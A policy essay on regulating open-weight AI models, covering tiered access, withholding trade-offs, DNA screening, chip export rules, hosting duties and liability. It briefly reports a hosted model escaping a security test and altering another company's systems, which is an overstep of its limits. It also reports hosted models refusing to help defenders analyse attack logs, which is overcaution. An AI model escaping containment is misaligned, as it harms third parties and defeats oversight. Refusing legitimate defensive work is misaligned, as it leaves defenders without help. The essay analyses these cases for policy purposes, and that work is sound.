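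*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) says that the review apparently leaves out open-weight models. That seems backwards, because a provider can repair a hosted model later if reviewers miss a problem, but the review is the last chance to catch one in an open-weight model. MacCarthy's example is Meta's hosted Muse Spark 1.1, which escaped from a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt it from the same testing.

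Reviewers can test an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, which answers the usual objection that there is no point in reviewing safeguards that users can strip out. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss assumed that someone would remove them, and a government laboratory could repeat that test on any model a developer submitted. MacCarthy answers the objection by saying that people can get round the safeguards of closed models too. That answer is weaker, because the provider of a closed model has some chance of stopping them.

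If a model did badly, officials would need something between full publication and none. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, because the industry has no common standard. They propose that developers should open a model only as far as they can show it is safe. Toh and Jain set out three tiers:

| Tier | Who gets access | Weights |
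|---|---|---|
| Learning | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| Exploration | Researchers and businesses, with more checks as ability rises | Open or restricted |
| Frontier | Vetted organisations with a legitimate need | No public download |

They would grade each system on its abilities, its autonomy, the damage possible in its field, and its purpose and safety record, then apply the highest tier that any one of these indicates. They want an independent body to decide, because nobody verifies the result when companies grade themselves, and legal thresholds are slow and coarse.

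The threshold for the third tier is hard to set. Toh and Jain reserve the tier for systems "at or near the frontier", but the best open-weight models are only months behind. If the tier began below them, Americans could not publish models comparable to those anyone can already download from a Chinese company. If it began above them, the threshold would have to move with each new Chinese release, as the one in the Diffusion Rule would have done.

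### Whom withholding delays

Restricted access can hinder defenders, as Hugging Face's staff found during the July intrusion. They first tried to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attacker's actions with leading hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model run on the company's own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Commey cautions that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen. An emergency mode for verified responders might have prevented this one.

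Restricting the release of weights would also hinder research. Outsiders need the weights to study how training data shapes a model or whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models for this reason. A general restriction would affect biology most, since its specialised models usually come with open weights.

Restricted access also gives AI companies a good deal of power. They now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A nuclear technician who loses certification must receive written reasons, whereas OpenAI's biology terms let it suspend a customer "in its sole discretion". In its analysis, RUSI asks what recourse people have when a company denies them access, and worries that without a common standard, governments will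 find it easier to pressure companies individually. Developers also have a commercial interest in keeping a model on their own servers, which protects their subscription income whether or not it makes anyone safer.

The most careful version of the case against withholding is Commey's mathematical model. It starts from the fact that people who can't get one AI model look for another. A spy agency might steal the weights, distil the model or use a foreign equivalent, while a small hospital's security team may have no such options. Commey assumes that each group finds a good enough substitute at a constant average rate, λ, per year. The chance that a member of the group still has nothing after *t* years is then

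e^(−λ*t*),

and this is also the share of the group to whom publication would bring something new. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year, publication would help about 39 percent of those attackers and 50 percent of the defenders, so withholding holds the defenders back more. But for opportunists with no other source, the rate is close to zero and the share close to 100 percent. They are the people whom withholding delays most, and the argument for it rests largely on how much harm they would do.

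Commey then adds the benefits of access, the harm from misuse and a penalty because nobody can recall published weights, and compares four policies. The welfare scores below have no natural unit, and higher (less negative) is better. The last column shows how often each policy scored best when Commey varied 13 of the assumptions.

| Policy | Score with the starting assumptions | Best in how many of 2,048 cases |
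|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then publication | −1.07 | 31% |
| Immediate publication with safeguards | −1.11 | 44% |
| Controlled access only | −1.46 | 18% |
| Immediate publication with minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 7% |

Commey chose the assumptions behind these percentages to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data, so the percentages are not probabilities. With a wider range of values, controlled access wins 32 percent of the time. The more robust finding is that removable safeguards can still be worth having, because they may deter many of the opportunists even though a spy agency will strip them out.

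Giving defenders a head start works only if they finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. If defenders finish at an average rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is now the attackers' rate. Suppose defenders need two years on average, attackers need three months, and the developer waits a year before publishing. The chance is only 11 percent. If defenders could do the work in about five months, it would be 38 percent. A longer wait would hardly improve either figure, because by then the attackers will nearly always have found something else.

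The gap between the best hosted and open-weight models in general ability is roughly three months, although Commey warns that such a gap differs from the time an attacker needs. The model's assumption that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently also doesn't fit the present situation. When a Chinese company publishes a strong model, both groups can download it on the same day, so American withholding harms defenders less. But running such a model can take a lot of hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, which a government can afford but a small hospital probably can't.

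Withholding therefore makes most sense when a model is well ahead of anything the public can download, and while defenders are using the time. Commey suggests tying the wait to results such as tested patches and protected systems, so that outsiders can tell whether it gives defenders a real head start or just privileges those with access. This approach suits hacking better than biology, where the equivalent of a patch may be a vaccine that takes years to develop.

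## What can still be controlled after weights are published

Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot control who runs them, so any control has to apply to something else the user needs. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints, which are the points in a supply chain that most users must pass and few suppliers control. Physical goods look more promising than files. Export controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods, according to *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026).

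Someone who wants to misuse a published model needs a place to download it and a computer that can run it. To make a pathogen, they also need biological material. They are still subject to criminal law.

| Where control attaches | Function it takes over | Who bears the duty | US law in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA orders | Denying materials, identifying buyers | Companies that sell DNA or the machines that make it | Binding for purchases by federally funded scientists | Private buyers |
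| Computing power | Denying equipment, authorising access | Chip exporters and data-centre operators | Licence for large-scale rental to Chinese companies | Small models and small jobs |
| Model-hosting sites and cloud providers | Monitoring, authorising access | The site or provider | No general duty to check users | Copies elsewhere, private machines |
| Users | Punishing, setting conditions | The user | Criminal law and some end-use bans | Someone has to identify the user first |

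### Screening DNA orders

A laboratory that needs a gene usually orders it online, and the supplier makes the DNA from the sequence the laboratory sends. Suppliers that screen orders use software to compare each one with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and they also check the customer. US health department guidance recommends that suppliers verify the customer's identity, consult the government's lists of blocked parties and look for red flags, according to *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

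These checks work the same way whether the buyer's instructions came from a colleague, a textbook or a private copy of a model, so screening is the nearest substitute for the locked pathogen store. IFP calls synthetic DNA the highest-leverage chokepoint in biology because almost every route to engineering a pandemic pathogen relies on it and only a few companies and countries supply complex genes.

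On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. It takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software verified by NIST, the government's standards institute. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Earlier rules relied largely on suppliers' word that they screened orders, but NIST will now test suppliers with trial orders.

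A scientist who buys elsewhere can lose federal funding immediately and be barred from it for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole university, so the university has a reason to supervise purchases much as it supervises access to select agents.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines must block any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. This restriction is probably harder to remove than any refusal trained into published weights, because removing it means changing the machine's hardware or firmware rather than fine-tuning a small model. But many older machines are already in use, and the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary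 of reporting in *Science*.

#### Orders that nobody checks

The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are not covered. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening, and *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026) points out that such a supplier can undercut more careful competitors on price and speed. Experts estimate that 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened, according to *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

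Screening may not need to cover every DNA supplier. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* sets a target of more than 80 percent of suppliers by 2030, provided that an attacker cannot easily tell which of the others would let an order through. The new policy makes that secrecy harder to keep, because scientists need to know which suppliers are certified. An uncertified supplier might still screen, so the list of certified suppliers does not fully reveal which ones don't, but a law that covered every supplier would not depend on secrecy. Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would move toward such a law. California's Assembly Bill 1864 would too, although The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that a patchwork of state rules would be easy to evade.

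Britain has had voluntary screening guidance for synthetic nucleic acids since 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding duties for suppliers as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, since foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell to American customers.

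#### How often screening misses

There is no reliable overall figure for how often suppliers miss dangerous orders. NIST placed twelve test orders, and suppliers processed three of them without follow-up. Some of those three may not have been failures, because the supplier may have judged the sequence safe or recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. In a tougher test in 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. Neither test shows how suppliers will perform under the new standards.

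The software also has to keep up with AI models, which can help redesign a sequence so that it no longer resembles anything on the list. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist quoted by 王, worries that the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves room for buyers who split an order among suppliers. Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds work on screening, has also become more cautious. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) says that new ways of assembling genomes from short pieces have made gene-length screening insufficient on its own. Sentinel Bio still expects better software and shorter screening windows to work, but says it would drop the strategy if it stopped being robust.

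Even perfect screening would leave other routes open. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that scientists can modify DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. Sentinel Bio is therefore starting a programme on contract research companies, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens. It also wants better ways to pass warnings to the police, which would partly replace the colleagues who might have reported a suspicious request.

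### Renting advanced chips

Large models need expensive hardware, so computing power is the other obvious physical point of control. Exporters already needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, but those companies could rent the same chips from a data centre in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to prevent this with its rule of 19 November 2026.

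An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies after delivery, so the operator of a data centre in Malaysia needs a licence if it takes on enough Chinese customers two years later. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days or face restrictions on future exports. BIS will decide on applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

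Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. It therefore scores

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

and the threshold equals 12,000,000 / 15,800, or about 760 chips. The rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a single large job over several buildings.

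#### How much hardware Kimi K3 needs

The same units give a rough idea of whether the rule could catch someone using a large open-weight model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file takes 20 of them.

Retraining every weight takes more memory, because the training program also stores the corrections and a running record for each weight. A common method needs about 16 bytes for each of the model's 2.8 trillion weights:

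2.8 × 10¹² × 16 ≈ 45 terabytes,

which is 560 H100s.

| Task with Kimi K3 | H100 chips | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the model in memory | 20 | 3% |
| Run it on the minimum that Moonshot recommends | 64 | 8% |
| Retrain every weight | 560 | 74% |

These are estimates, and the last is a minimum because training also needs working memory. But few people would retrain every weight. They could instead leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, which takes little more hardware than running the model.

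A data centre whose only Chinese customer was doing any of these things could therefore stay below the threshold. Customers from most other countries would not count towards it. BIS says the rule covers enough computing power to train or run advanced models, but the threshold fits training much better. At 40 percent of their top speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount that the abandoned Diffusion Rule treated as the mark of a leading model. The rule may slow the Chinese companies that build the next open-weight models, but it does little to restrict people who have already downloaded an existing one.

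American policy on chips has also been inconsistent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that in January 2026 the government reopened a way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China while Congress was showing more interest in restricting remote access.

### The case for governing hardware

Supporters of hardware controls point out that few countries make and own advanced chips. A report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party says China still cannot make leading AI chips at the scale or quality it wants and depends partly on foreign cloud computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites figures that put about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. Chips are also physical objects, so customs officers can seize them and nobody can copy them over the internet.

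*The Open-Weight Paradox* goes further than export licensing by proposing chips that keep a verifiable record of the training they perform and limit the computing power available for work without such a record. Anyone could still download the weights, but governments could supervise the machines that run them. If this worked, it would be the only measure in this section that restored monitoring inside a private data centre.

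Existing chips are a problem for the proposal, because most owners would have no reason to replace them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* acknowledges this, as well as the difficulty of checking records from so many machines and the threat to civil liberties. Chips can also be smuggled. In 2025 the US Justice Department broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips in about eight months.

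The more serious objection is that removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing power. A limit on large jobs would not stop it, and it might look like any other short job in a chip's records.

Small models don't need a data centre. A model with 8 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up about 4 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop with free software such as Ollama or LM Studio. All but two of the models that Hossain and colleagues stripped of their safeguards were this size or smaller. The cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024, partly because smaller models became as capable. As small models improve, limits on hardware that restrict access to a dangerous ability today may no longer do so in a few years.

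Khawam's principle therefore holds better for training models than for running them. Chip controls can affect who trains the next large model, and for a while they can make it harder to run the largest ones privately. They have almost no effect on the smaller models already on people's laptops.

### Hosting sites and cloud providers

A site such as Hugging Face could appoint someone like the responsible official in a pathogen laboratory. That person could require identification from anyone who downloads the most capable models, keep a record of downloads, and remove versions that their makers advertise as never refusing a request.

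A laboratory can cut off someone's access to anthrax by disabling their entry card, because the anthrax stays in the building, but a user banned from Hugging Face keeps any model files they have already downloaded. If a model is taken down, people can turn to another site, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, or share the files directly. Download records might still help investigators.

A cloud provider is more like the laboratory, because the model runs on the provider's machines and stops when the provider closes the account. A provider that sells access to a model's answers can screen requests, but one that only rents out servers knows just who is paying and how much computing power they use. To know what the model was being asked, it would have to inspect the customer's private work, and a hospital that rents a server to keep patient records private would have good reason to object.

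American law currently requires little of either kind of company. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report the training of large models. Steptoe's *Artificial Intelligence and the Landscape of US National Security Law* (2024) covers these proposals in detail. Commerce never put them into effect, and the executive order behind them was later revoked. The November 2026 rule makes data centres check who owns their customers, but only to find companies from China and the other listed countries. In Europe, the Digital Services Act requires hosting sites to deal with reports of illegal content, but a model isn't illegal just because someone could misuse it.

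After Moonshot published Kimi K3, people in Washington discussed making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", Lawfare reported. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the government seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. A listing wouldn't stop Americans from downloading what those companies publish.

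Critics worry that duties on distributors would end open access without making anyone safer. One Just Security essay argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check every customer, defeating the point of publishing, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. Another warns that shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also argues for abandoning export controls that do not achieve their aims, but accepts that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act.

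These objections are strong against identity checks for every download, but weaker against rules for companies that run the largest models for customers, because those companies already know who pays them. Requiring them to keep basic records, respond to warnings and suspend accounts used for attacks would leave the weights public. However, a banned user could still move to a provider abroad.

### Users and the purposes they may pursue

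Criminal law is the only control that needs no adjustment for open weights, because it applies whether or not someone used AI to commit the crime. It also covers people a licensing office could not reach, such as someone in Ohio who downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American hospital.

End-use bans in export law work less well. Mayer Brown explains that the ban on supplying foreign military-intelligence services, which Lutnick cited against Anthropic, applies only to items "subject to" the export regulations. Published weights are outside those regulations, so the ban does not cover downloaded copies.

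Two export rules do apply to users. The first is section 744.6, which restricts what Americans do for foreign weapons programmes even when no American technology is involved. An American engineer who fine-tuned Kimi K3 for a foreign missile programme could need a licence for the work, though not for the model. The second is the control on technology, which also covers information that a model produces, as Just Security points out. If an engineer uses a privately run model to obtain an unpublished procedure for making a controlled material and emails it to a customer abroad, the engineer is the exporter, and the email may be the only record.

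Civil liability can make businesses more careful, though it will not deter someone who intends to cause harm. The European Union's revised product-liability directive covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, it makes companies that deploy modified models liable for the harm they cause. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model for hospitals would have a reason to test whether the fine-tuning had weakened the model's safeguards.

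Criminal penalties deter people only if investigators can identify who was responsible. In biology that means tracing an outbreak to its source, and *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of attribution as a deterrent in itself. Records kept for other reasons can help. A flagged DNA order or a suspended cloud account gives the police a name and a date, which a private copy of a model does not. Screening is therefore useful even when the order turns out to be harmless.

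### Functions with no good replacement

DNA screening has no equivalent for hacking, because an attacker needs no special material, only a computer and a target. The cheapest open-weight models cost so little to run that computing costs won't keep many people out. Cloud providers can close some accounts, but otherwise defenders have to repair their systems and watch for intrusions. These measures reduce the damage without controlling the attacker's tools.

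Once weights are published, the developer can no longer monitor how the model is used, and others can do so only where the user relies on someone else's service. Nobody can see what a person asks a model on a laptop, and chips that might record it are still only a proposal. The developer also cannot enforce conditions of use when it doesn't know who agreed to them.

Access to published weights cannot be fully revoked. If testers discovered in 2027 that Kimi K3 was far more dangerous than anyone had realised, Moonshot could publish a safer version and Hugging Face could remove the original. Cloud providers could refuse to run the original, and DNA suppliers could add new sequences to their lists. These steps would keep the original from many people who had not yet downloaded it and make some misuse harder for everyone. But anyone with a copy on a private server could go on using it, fine-tuning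 it and giving it to others.
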